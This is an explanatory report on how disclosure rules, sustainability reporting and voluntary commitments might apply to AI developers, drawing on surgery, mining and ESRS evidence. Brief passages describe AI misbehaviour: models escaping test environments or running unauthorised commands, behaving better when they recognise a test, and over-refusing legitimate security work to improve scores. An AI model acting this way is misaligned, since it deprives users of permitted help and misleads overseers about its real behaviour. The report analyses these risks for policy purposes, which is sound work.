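In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Surgeons could improve their figures by operating better, or by avoiding patients who were likely to die for reasons the adjustment missed. In 2003 David Dranove and colleagues compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere. They found that bypass operations had shifted towards healthier patients, and that sicker patients had worse outcomes and higher costs.

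A developer could improve its figures in a similar way. If it had to publish how often its model gave dangerous answers about computer security, it could train the model to refuse nearly every question on the subject. The published rate would fall, but people defending hospitals and water systems would lose a useful tool. The developer could also lower the rate by choosing easier tests.

Companies covered by the American law on conflict minerals often did not have the information they were required to report, because a manufacturer may be many suppliers away from the mine. After the first reports in 2014, the US Government Accountability Office found that most companies could not determine whether their minerals came from Congo or its neighbours. The law may also have hurt people in the region. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim found in 2017 that it was followed by more looting of civilians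 and by a shift of militia fighting towards gold mines that the policy had left unregulated. Congo's own temporary mining ban overlapped with the law, so their effects are difficult to separate.

Britain's Modern Slavery Act requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish an annual statement on forced labour in their business and supply chains, but they can comply by stating that they have taken no steps. In 2021 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaign organisation, estimated that about two in five companies did not meet even the formal requirements, and found that no company had been taken to court for it. The Act may have done some good, given the weak improvement among British companies in the study by de Villiers and colleagues, but the statements would not show this because they need not contain any measure of forced labour.

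### An audit of face-analysis systems

The nearest AI precedent is a public audit that no law required. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of how accurately systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and reported the results in 2019. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named and whose systems misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

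This looks like a difference-in-differences result, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so we cannot know how much they had already improved. The named companies may also have improved more on this kind of photograph than in general. Even so, changes this large within about a year suggest that the companies could have fixed much of the problem sooner. The audit was designed to measure only accuracy, not harms such as surveillance, which a more accurate system may make easier.

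### What the successful mandates share

| Disclosure | What it covered | Who produced the figures | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mines | Injuries, citations, danger orders | Mine operators and inspectors | Citations and injuries fell |
| UK carbon | Total emissions | Companies, by accepted methods | Emissions fell |
| US plants | Emissions by plant and process | Plants, with checks by the EPA | Emissions fell after publication |
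| Face-analysis audit | Error rates by sex and skin type | Outside researchers | Error gaps narrowed |
| EU directive | Broad topics, no fixed indicators | Companies | Studies disagree |
| China, 2008 | Broad topics, little guidance | Companies | Local pollution and profits fell |
| China, 2016 | Contributions to poverty relief | Companies | Donations and pollution rose |
| Heart surgery | Deaths after operations | State authorities | Sicker patients fared worse |

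In the first four cases, the harm was countable and frequent enough for a change to show within a few years. Each figure described one identifiable company and was seen by someone who could affect that company, whether a fund manager, a competitor, a senator or a journalist. In all four cases, an outsider had decided what to measure.

Other researchers have drawn up similar lists. Hombach and Sellhorn, whose criteria Downar and colleagues apply to the British law, add that the information should bear on the company's value and that managers should be able to improve the outcome. Disclosing an impact may therefore work partly by making it a financial matter, as the fall in the mine owners' share prices suggests. Leong and Hazelton, on whom de Villiers and colleagues rely, stress that readers need outside benchmarks and data at the right level of detail.

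China's 2008 mandate fits these lists poorly, because pollution apparently fell even though the reports were vague. Precise figures may have mattered less there because officials had enough power over companies. Heart surgery reporting fits the lists well but still went wrong, which suggests a further condition that a company should not be able to improve its figure without reducing the harm. These conditions come from a handful of cases and from explanations written afterwards, so they are more useful as a checklist than as a law.

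### Discrimination, misuse and loss of control

Discrimination by AI models meets most of the conditions. A tester can give a model thousands of pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and count how often it ranks them differently. The test measures one specific model, outsiders can repeat it, and regulators, courts and business customers can act on the result. The result is harder to attribute to the developer when an employer adapts the model or combines it with other software. A developer might also train its model to pass a well-known test, so testers would have to keep changing the applications.

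Misuse in cyberattacks is common enough to count, but a simple count would mislead because it depends on how hard each developer looks. Suppose that two developers each have 1,000 customers who use their models for hacking. One looks hard and finds 900 of them, while the other finds 100. The published counts would make the first developer's problem look nine times as large. Victims can't correct the error, because they rarely know which model an attacker used. A fairer measure would be the share of a fixed set of attacks that each model helps to complete, published without details that would help a hacker. Developers would also need to report how often the model refuses legitimate security work, since they could otherwise improve their scores by refusing more of it, as surgeons can improve theirs by turning away high-risk patients.

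No catastrophic loss of control over an AI system has happened, so researchers cannot measure whether disclosure makes such events less frequent. They can count less serious events, such as a model escaping its test environment or running unauthorised commands. Imminent danger orders in mines are similar, because they record serious hazards before anyone is killed. But a government inspector issues those orders, whereas AI developers mostly record their own near misses. California's lawsuit against OpenAI depends partly on whether the company published all the near misses it knew about.

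Another problem with counting near misses is that a developer that tests more will find more. The mine study measured citations per hour of inspection to correct for this. An equivalent for AI would be escapes per thousand runs of a standard test, carried out by someone other than the developer. Even that figure might be too low if a model behaved better because it recognised the test.

### Concentration of power

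The concentration of power fails nearly every condition. It has no agreed unit, it develops over years, and several developers and governments contribute to it at once. A developer could publish its market share, its share of the world's AI chips or the number of public agencies that depend on its models. A competition authority could use these figures, but none of them would show when dependence had become harmful. A developer could also reduce its reported share by working through partners while keeping its influence, and as it grew more powerful, it could more easily resist anyone who tried to act on the figures.

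## What the first double-materiality reports contained

European companies published their first ESRS reports in 2025 and their second in 2026, both under the original, longer version of the standards. It is too early to measure the reports' effects, but supervisors and researchers have read several hundred of them. Almost every company reported on climate change, its own workforce and business conduct. Fewer than half reported on the communities they affect, and many explained their choices in wording that could apply to any company.

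### Which topics companies found material

The original ESRS cover ten topics. EFRAG's *State of Play 2025* (2025) analyses 656 reports on the 2024 financial year, and its *State of Play 2026* (2026) analyses 905 reports on 2025. For both, EFRAG had an AI system read the reports and checked samples of its answers by hand. For *Double Materiality in Practice* (2026), Nahrstedt classified the reports of 241 large listed companies manually. *Materiality matters (!)* (2025), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), draws on examinations of 91 companies from 23 countries by the national supervisors that ESMA coordinates.

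| Topic | EFRAG, 2025 (905 companies) | Nahrstedt, 2024 (241) | ESMA, 2024 (91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 99% | over 99% | 100% |
| Own workforce | 99% | over 99% | 99% |
| Business conduct | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Workers in the value chain | 68% | 71% | 69% |
| Resource use and circular economy | 67% | 80% | 78% |
| Consumers and end-users | 64% | 71% | 71% |
| Affected communities | 31% | 38% | 48% |

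The supervisors did not aim for a representative sample. Half of the companies in their sample had about 10,000 employees or more, which may partly explain why affected communities appear more often there.

In EFRAG's second review, the average company found 6.4 of the ten topics material and listed about 30 separate impacts, risks and opportunities. Only about a tenth of companies in the first review found all ten topics material. The number of items listed varied by country, averaging 44 for Spanish companies and 40 for Italian ones. Companies in both countries also wrote longer reports than Nordic companies, and EFRAG thinks this may be due to national habits and copying peers. If these habits affect how much companies write, they may also affect what companies judge to be material.

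### Communities compared with workers and consumers

Allmendinger and colleagues found that American filings almost never mention AI's harm to society, and they cite Nahrstedt for a similar pattern in Europe. They write that companies are less likely to consider harm to affected communities material than harm to workers or consumers. The table shows that this ranking is correct, but the word "harm" goes beyond what Nahrstedt measured.

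Nahrstedt counted a topic as material if the company named any negative impact, positive impact, financial risk or financial opportunity under it. The percentages therefore show how often companies considered each group worth reporting on, whether or not they acknowledged harming it. For example, a bank that named only a business opportunity in serving new customers would count towards the figure for consumers. Companies named positive impacts more often than negative ones under both consumers and communities.

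Some of the gap may also be justified, because a software company may do less damage to its neighbours than a power company does. Nine of the 11 utilities in Nahrstedt's sample found affected communities material, compared with five of the 23 information technology companies. The utilities probably did so because they build infrastructure and use a lot of land.

### What the impact test added

None of these studies reports how often a topic was material on impact alone, but Nahrstedt's climate figures allow a rough estimate. Of the companies that found climate change material, 97.8% named a negative impact and 90.2% named a financial risk, so between 7.6% and 9.8% named a negative impact but no financial risk. Some of those may have named a financial opportunity, which also makes a topic financially material. Climate change was therefore material on impact alone for at most about a tenth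 of these companies. The share is probably higher for topics where governments have done less to make companies pay for the harm they cause.

Counting topics also understates the effect, because the two tests can identify different items within one topic. In EFRAG's second review, the average company listed 6.5 items about its workforce, of which 4.9 were impacts on employees. It listed 6.3 about climate, of which about 5.1 were risks or opportunities for the company. A company reporting only for investors could have kept most of the climate items but would have had much less reason to include the workforce ones. About half of the workforce impacts were positive, however, so some of the extra material was companies describing the good they do.

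The second year of reports is better evidence. Nahrstedt followed 202 companies into 2025 and found that they named fewer financial risks and opportunities under almost every topic, while the number of negative impacts stayed level overall. Among industrial companies, the share that named a financial risk from resource use and waste fell by 13.8 percentage points, yet the share that found each topic material barely changed. A topic stays in the report as long as one negative impact remains, so the impact test apparently kept in some topics that companies no longer considered financially important. Nahrstedt suggests that a company can more easily reconsider a forecast about its own finances than a harm that people have already traced to it. If so, discrimination by AI models would be more likely to stay in a developer's report than concentration of power.

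PwC's *What's material now?* compares companies' first ESRS reports with their reports from the year before. Half the companies disclosed more material matters than before and 27% disclosed fewer. A third changed their judgement on affected communities, and 70% of those added an impact on the rights of Indigenous peoples. That would be nearly a quarter of PwC's companies. EFRAG found that fewer than 5% of companies reported on Indigenous peoples' rights, so PwC's group was probably unusual. The earlier directive also required companies to report on their impacts, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the impact test.

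Companies did not always disclose much about the harms they had judged material. They set measurable targets for only about half of their material topics. EFRAG's staff read 50 of the first-year reports themselves and found that 78% of the companies disclosed whether severe human rights incidents had occurred in their own operations, but only 5% of those, or about two companies, reported any. The others may have had no incidents, or they may not have looked for them thoroughly.

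### Thresholds and scores

ESMA found that 62% of companies had explained their materiality assessment well enough to meet the purpose of the requirement. Almost 80% disclosed something about their thresholds, while 17 of the 91 disclosed nothing. A critical reader might judge the disclosures more harshly than the supervisors did, because supervisors rated them "sufficient" if they had no significant doubts about compliance.

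Companies explained their financial thresholds best. Some tied them to revenue or profit and gave the figure. For impacts, many adopted the scoring system in EFRAG's guidance and reported that a topic was material if it scored above a cutoff, such as 2 out of 5. Several repeated the steps in the guidance without explaining what a score of 2 or 3 meant in their own business. One better example gave a definition specific enough for readers to dispute. It rated the scope of environmental damage as low if it occurred in one location, medium if in a few, high if widespread, and very high if in all locations.

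The missing detail matters because small differences in scoring method can reverse the result. Suppose two AI developers have chatbots that occasionally give dangerous medical advice. Both rate the harm 5 out of 5 for scale, 1 for scope because few users are affected, and 3 for how hard it is to put right. Both rate its likelihood 3, multiply severity by likelihood, and report anything that scores at least 10. The first developer uses the highest of its three severity ratings and gets 5 × 3 = 15, so it reports the harm. The second averages them and gets 3 × 3 = 9, so it leaves the harm out. The second method is hard to defend, since any one of the three components can make an impact severe. But if the developer published only its threshold, readers would not know that it had used an average.

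Companies also differed on whether to count their safeguards when scoring an impact. The original standards required them to judge an impact as it would be without any mitigation. Supervisors could tell that 72.5% of companies had done this. Most of the others left it unclear, and a few openly lowered their scores to reflect their own controls. ESMA warns that such differences make it hard to compare companies even within the same industry.

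Readers learned least about the topics that companies judged immaterial. The original standards asked companies for some explanation of how they had examined environmental and governance topics, even those they found immaterial. Just over half of the companies provided enough of this information, and more than a quarter provided none. Readers of those reports could not tell whether a company had investigated its effect on biodiversity, for example, and found little, or had hardly investigated at all.

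### Whom companies asked

In the first year, 97% of companies consulted people inside the company, mainly employees, according to EFRAG. About 70% consulted customers, 65% suppliers and 60% investors. Only 33% consulted non-governmental organisations, 30% communities and 11% trade unions. Companies heard mostly from people who work for them, trade with them or own them, although the impact test is also supposed to identify harm to others.

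Financial companies often consulted substitutes instead of local communities. They asked clients how banking and insurance affect people, or asked regulators and campaign groups about social concerns. Some of EFRAG's examples include investors and financial analysts, who are poorly placed to speak for people harmed by a bank-financed project. A developer would also be tempted to use substitutes, because the people at risk from an AI-assisted cyberattack could live anywhere and don't know they are at risk. Security researchers, hospitals and consumer groups could speak for some of them, but the developer would choose which of these to consult.

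Supervisors can challenge an assessment they find weak. ESMA (2026) reports that they carried out 263 examinations of ESRS reports in 2025 and took 60 formal actions. In 55 of these, the company only had to correct the problem in a later report, and two companies had to reissue the report they had already published. Enforcement has been more active than Le Goff (2025) suggests in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI*, which argues that the CSRD lacks robust enforcement and imposes no sanctions. Still, a company that left out a contested harm in 2025 risked little more than an instruction to correct the omission in its next report. Supervisors may become stricter, because they were deliberately patient in a year when companies were learning the rules and politicians were rewriting them.

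### How AI appeared in the reports

Companies that wanted to report on AI had to add the subject themselves, because it is not among the ten topics. In ESMA's sample, 24 companies (26.4%) added a matter on data, cybersecurity or the use of AI. ESMA counted these subjects together, so at most 24 companies discussed AI itself. The combined category was the most common addition, ahead of innovation and tax. Only about a tenth of the sample worked in telecoms, technology or defence, which suggests that most of the 24 use AI rather than develop it.

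Other companies reported what seemed to be the same issues under consumers or business conduct. Someone comparing two companies' AI risks would therefore have to search at least three parts of each report and might find no measure that both companies used. ESMA suggested guidance on where to report these issues.

Technology companies' choices of topic suggest what a European AI developer's peers would consider normal. In Nahrstedt's sample, 65% of the information technology companies found consumers and end-users material, and 22% found affected communities material. In communication services, 21 of the 22 companies found consumers material. Someone defrauded by a chatbot user does not fit easily under either topic, because the victim may never have been the developer's customer and the ESRS define affected communities largely by where people live or work. A developer that followed its peers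 could therefore describe its users at length and hardly mention the people those users harm.

Reports should be more useful on AI's environmental effects, because these can be measured in established units. Le Goff points out that the CSRD could require AI providers to disclose emissions and resource use that they now rarely publish in full. But EFRAG found that more than two-thirds of companies with a material topic such as water or pollution gave only company-wide figures. Practically none broke down water use by river basin, so a town that shares its water supply with a data centre would learn very little from the totals.

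Allmendinger and colleagues propose comparing ESRS reports with the same AI incidents they matched to American filings. That would be the most direct way to learn whether an impact test leads companies to disclose harms such as the loss of traffic at Turkish news sites. Until someone does this, the case for double materiality in AI depends mainly on what the rule requires, and less on what companies have reported under it.

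### Length, cost and practice

Companies complained that the standards demanded too much. Their first-year reports averaged 115 pages and ranged from about 25 to about 440. In the second year, sustainability took up about a third of the pages in the average annual report, yet only 6% of companies provided an executive summary. Nahrstedt analyzed word and sentence length in 161 English-language reports and estimated that a reader would need about 21 years of education, roughly the time it takes to earn a doctorate, to follow them easily.

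A report's length was almost unrelated to the number of material topics or the size of the company. EFRAG's staff found extended narrative and repetition in some of the longer reports, so companies could have shortened them without leaving out any harms. Many users don't read the reports from start to finish. The Sustainability Reporting Navigator, an online platform for searching CSRD reports, has received thousands of queries, most often about emissions, workforce data, governance and materiality assessments. Its users are not typical of the public, but their queries show some demand for knowing how companies decided what to report.

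The cost is harder to judge because these studies counted pages and topics, not money. EFRAG forecasts that the revised standards will cut costs by about a third, but that figure covers the whole report, not just the materiality assessment. Some of the burden arose because companies lacked data. Only 7% of those that found supplier relations material disclosed how quickly they pay small suppliers. The rest often couldn't because their software didn't identify which suppliers were small. ESMA accepted part of the complaint and recommended simplifying some of the detail about process, but it also urged companies to explain their judgements better.

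Defenders of the standards reply that a first attempt is bound to be clumsy and that companies improve with practice. The second-year reports support this slightly. Nahrstedt could not tell which kinds of impact or risk lay behind the results of 19 of 241 companies (8%) in the first year and 7 of 202 (3.5%) in the second. Among companies that appear in both of EFRAG's reviews, the average report shrank from 108 pages to 103, but the reports were no easier to read.

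The studies disagree on whether companies also became more selective. Companies that appeared in both of EFRAG's reviews found an average of 6.6 topics material in the second year, up from 6.3, while the companies in Nahrstedt's study found slightly fewer than before. The share of companies that found pollution material rose by five percentage points in EFRAG's group and fell by four and a half in Nahrstedt's. The samples differ, and when EFRAG tested its AI system on each question, it accepted up to four wrong answers in 50, so changes of this size may mean very little. If lists of topics did get shorter, the reason could be that companies learned to discard trivial matters, copied their competitors, or began cutting early because they expected looser rules.

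### What the revised standards change for a developer

The revised ESRS encourage companies to judge whole topics from the top down. EFRAG found that only 5% of companies took this approach for 2025. The revised standards also limit the evidence a company must gather to what it can obtain without undue cost or effort. This saves a retailer time in deciding whether its employees are a material topic, without making the answer less reliable. An AI developer knows much less about the effects of its newest model, and the evidence needed to settle the question may be expensive. For example, testing whether a model helps novices plan a biological attack requires specialists, time and secure facilities. The developer would decide whether the cost was undue, unless a supervisor disagreed. If other laws required the developer to run such tests, it would find it harder to claim undue cost because it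 would already have the results.

Existing safeguards can now also lower the score of a potential harm. Suppose a developer's materiality threshold is 10 out of 25, and it rates the danger that its model will assist cyberattacks at 20 without safeguards and 6 with them. Under the original rule it would have reported the danger and described the safeguards, but now it could conclude that the danger is not material and leave out both, even though the low score depends entirely on the safeguards. Outsiders may want to question those safeguards, since developers' confidence in them is one of the most contested subjects in AI safety.

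The experience of 2025 and 2026 suggests that companies report reliably on subjects that all their peers report on, and that a developer's most disputed risks are not yet among those subjects. To be reported, loss of control, job losses and the concentration of power would each have to meet a threshold that the developer had set after discussions with people it had chosen. A supervisor could make this harder to abuse without a change in the law, because the revised standards still require a company to disclose the judgements that most affected its result. A developer's decision to leave out loss of control would surely be one of those judgements.

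## Comparing claims with conduct

A sustainability report shows which subjects a company chose to cover, but readers usually can't tell from it whether the company acted as it says. Researchers have therefore compared companies' statements with records of their conduct, such as fines and emissions. They found that companies and funds that advertise their responsibility often behave no better than others, and sometimes worse. Few independent records of AI developers' conduct exist, so studies of developers have mostly compared one public statement with another.

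### False claims, selective disclosure, vagueness and silence

The simplest form of greenwashing is a false claim. Volkswagen sold diesel cars as clean, but their software cut emissions only during official tests. In selective disclosure, a company publishes true, flattering figures and leaves out the damaging ones. A vague commitment, such as a promise to "strive for" lower emissions, misleads because nobody can prove that the company broke it.

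Some companies say nothing because a critic or a court could use what they say against them. Their silence leaves the public as uninformed as greenwashing does, though it isn't strictly greenwashing because it doesn't make the company look good. It can also hide good conduct. South Pole, a climate consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject, surveyed about 1,200 companies in 2022 and found that nearly a quarter did not plan to publicise their science-based climate targets.

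*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) classifies the ways companies make misleading claims about AI. A company might relabel ordinary rule-based software as AI, hide that people review the system's output, or publish an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. The paper does not count how often companies do these things.

### Words and records in other industries

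To detect selective disclosure, a researcher needs to know what a company left out. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, studied 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. A data firm had listed the environmental indicators relevant to each company and estimated how much damage each one represented. The researchers then calculated:

*selective disclosure* = (share of relevant indicators published) − (share of total damage those indicators represent)

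Suppose ten indicators are relevant to a company and it publishes eight, but those eight account for only 10% of the damage. The company looks 80% transparent, and its score is the difference between the two percentages, 80 − 10 = 70 percentage points. A company that publishes all its relevant indicators scores 100 − 100 = 0.

The most damaging companies were less selective than others, especially in countries where campaigners and the press could watch them closely. Marquis and colleagues attribute this to scrutiny. If they are right, frontier developers may be more open about harms that outside researchers already test for than about harms that nobody watches. Nobody can yet calculate the same score for a developer, because there is no agreed estimate of the damage from each risk.

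Vagueness is easier to measure at scale. In *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions, and Reputation Risk* (2024), Bingler, Kraus and colleagues used a language model to find climate commitments in 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020. Their "cheap talk" index is the share of those commitments that contain nothing specific. Companies had more cheap talk if they publicly supported a voluntary climate-reporting initiative and less if their investors pressed them directly. More cheap talk also went with faster growth in emissions. These are correlations, and the index measures how specific a promise is, not whether the company kept it, so a specific but false promise would still score well.

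In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal compared companies' claims with regulators' compliance records. In August 2019, 181 American chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a lobby group, that companies should serve all their stakeholders and not only shareholders. The paper found that the signatories' companies broke environmental and labour laws more often than others in the same industries, paid more in penalties and spent more on lobbying. Regulators may look harder at famous companies, so the gap in actual conduct could be smaller than the records suggest.

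*Do ESG Funds Make Stakeholder-Friendly Investments?* (2022) compared 147 American funds that called themselves ESG funds with other funds run by the same managers. The ESG funds held companies with worse compliance records and higher carbon emissions per dollar of revenue, but those companies were more likely to publish their emissions. ESG scores, which differ a good deal between raters, rose with the amount a company disclosed but not with its compliance record, so a fund that picked stocks by these scores would have favored companies that disclosed more.

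A more recent study, *Limited Accountability and Awareness of Corporate Emissions Target Outcomes* by Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu (2025), examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020. About 9% missed their targets, and another 31% stopped mentioning them. Press coverage and environmental scores improved when companies announced targets, but neither changed noticeably when companies failed to meet them, and nor did share prices. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and face almost no penalty for abandoning it.

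### Scores for the White House commitments

Sixteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect their model weights and report on safety. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

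The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored 13%. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared safety information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

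A company that scored zero for securing its weights may have protected them well and published nothing, perhaps for security reasons. High scores can also mislead, since companies that make no audio or image models received full marks for watermarking audio and images. Meta received credit for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. The study also has no baseline from before the commitments, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed anything.

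Wang, Huang and colleagues measured whether the public could verify that a company had kept a promise, which is different from whether the company kept it. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count and require companies to publish it. Studies of ESG funds suggest that the difference between verification and conduct matters, because in that industry the amount a company disclosed was a poor guide to its conduct.

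Even a promise that includes a specific figure may be impossible for outsiders to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, over the next four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team responsible had never received close to that share. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Outsiders could not determine whether OpenAI had kept its promise because it had not published how it divided its computing power.

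Changes in written policy are easier to follow. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their AI and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. A company that openly changes a policy has not lied about it, but people who chose an employer or supplier because of the old policy learned that it offered them little protection.

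### Anthropic's commitment to pause

The most disputed reversal concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. From 2023 the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and to stop if those safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that promise with a new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The industry-wide measures are stricter, and Anthropic says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

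In the policy, Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, which might make the world less safe. Anthropic adds that this "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

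Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons. First, its thresholds were ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but a longer laboratory trial did not show that it was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for future models on its own, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

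In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old promise had an exception from the policy's second version onwards. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Many people still understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

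Anthropic still says it will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It says it will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and its own are worse. Both conditions depend on Anthropic's judgement of other companies, often from limited information. The company has also kept its existing safeguards.

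Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some close observers now consider any developer's safety commitment worthless. On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, helped publicise *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center also accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

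The word "quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic announced the new policy, explained it at length and published the old versions. The charge about lobbying is at best incomplete, because Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025. But the central complaint has merit. Anthropic received credit for its promise to pause for two and a half years, then withdrew the promise before it had ever had to pause. By Anthropic's own account, the policy did affect its conduct in the meantime. The company built filters against chemical and biological misuse to comply, and turned on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. The record suggests that voluntary commitments can lead a company to take precautions it can take without falling behind competitors, but it gives no evidence that such commitments would hold if keeping them meant falling behind.

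Anyone checking Anthropic's conduct also has to know which promise was in force at the time, because the company had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May 2026, according to its list of past versions.

### Safety scores that track capability

A developer can also make its models look safer through its choice of tests. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests of how safely models behave, measured anything separate from general ability. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated how closely its ranking of models matched each safety benchmark's ranking. On their scale, 100% means an identical order, 0% means no relation, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to score worse on the safety benchmark.

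| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Bias in ambiguous situations (BBQ) | −37% |
| Resisting prompts written by people to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, publish its better scores and present them as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". The scores may be accurate, and people benefit if a more capable model repeats fewer falsehoods. But it is misleading to suggest that the company made a special effort or that its models became safer overall, since the larger model would probably also know more about biological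 weapons.

The models in that study are now old, but later work supports a more complicated version of the finding. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026) compared 56 benchmarks across 53 models. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other benchmarks of the same kind, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests presented as measuring the same safety property often ranked models differently, so a developer could choose to publish results from whichever test its model did best on.

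The accuracy score on BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies publish with new models. A typical question mentions that Maria and John go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may one that reasons badly. The score has behaved more like a reasoning test than a bias test.

A test's scoring rule can also mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) examines R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether recorded actions by AI agents were unsafe. If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time, whatever the record shows, scores 2*π*/(1 + *π*). In R-Judge *π* is 0.527, so this strategy scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models tested. The study also found an apparent trade-off between two safety tests among seven models,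 but it disappeared when the researchers compared 18. A developer that compares its results with those of only a few rivals could easily report a similar chance pattern as a finding.

### Enforcement against misleading claims

American authorities have so far acted mostly against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had falsely claimed to use AI. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In independent testing on ordinary text, it was right 53% of the time. These cases were fairly easy to prove because someone could test the product.

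The FTC's 2024 case against IntelliVision is closer to being about harm to others. The company claimed that its facial-recognition software had no racial or gender bias, and the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence. A developer's claim that its model cannot help terrorists would be harder to disprove, because the necessary tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous.

A mining case is the nearest precedent for claims about catastrophic risk. In January 2019 a dam owned by the Brazilian company Vale collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC alleged that Vale had misled investors about the safety of its dams, including in its sustainability reports, and Vale settled for $55.9 million in 2023. Investor law can therefore apply to false statements about danger to the public, although in this case the SEC acted only after the disaster, and on behalf of shareholders rather than the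 families of the dead.

SB 53 could allow earlier action, because California can enforce its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk without waiting for investors to lose money. The penalties also apply to a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025). This makes a published promise enforceable but also gives the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic meets such legal requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and puts its more ambitious goals in the voluntary policy and a roadmap that it describes as nonbinding. Anthropic does not give liability as a reason for the February change. A false statement about catastrophic risk in any of these documents could still break the law.

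Consumer-protection law covers more ordinary harms. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

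The two sides are partly talking about different things, since OpenAI describes its precautions and the states describe what happened to users. Both could be right, because a company may have better protections than its rivals and still overstate how safe its product is. Much may depend on whether the courts treat "safe" as a factual claim or as ordinary sales talk. If they treat it as sales talk, other developers will learn that a general assurance carries less legal risk than a specific one.

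### Whether liability makes companies more candid

Liability makes lying more expensive, but it does not affect every kind of misleading statement in the same way.

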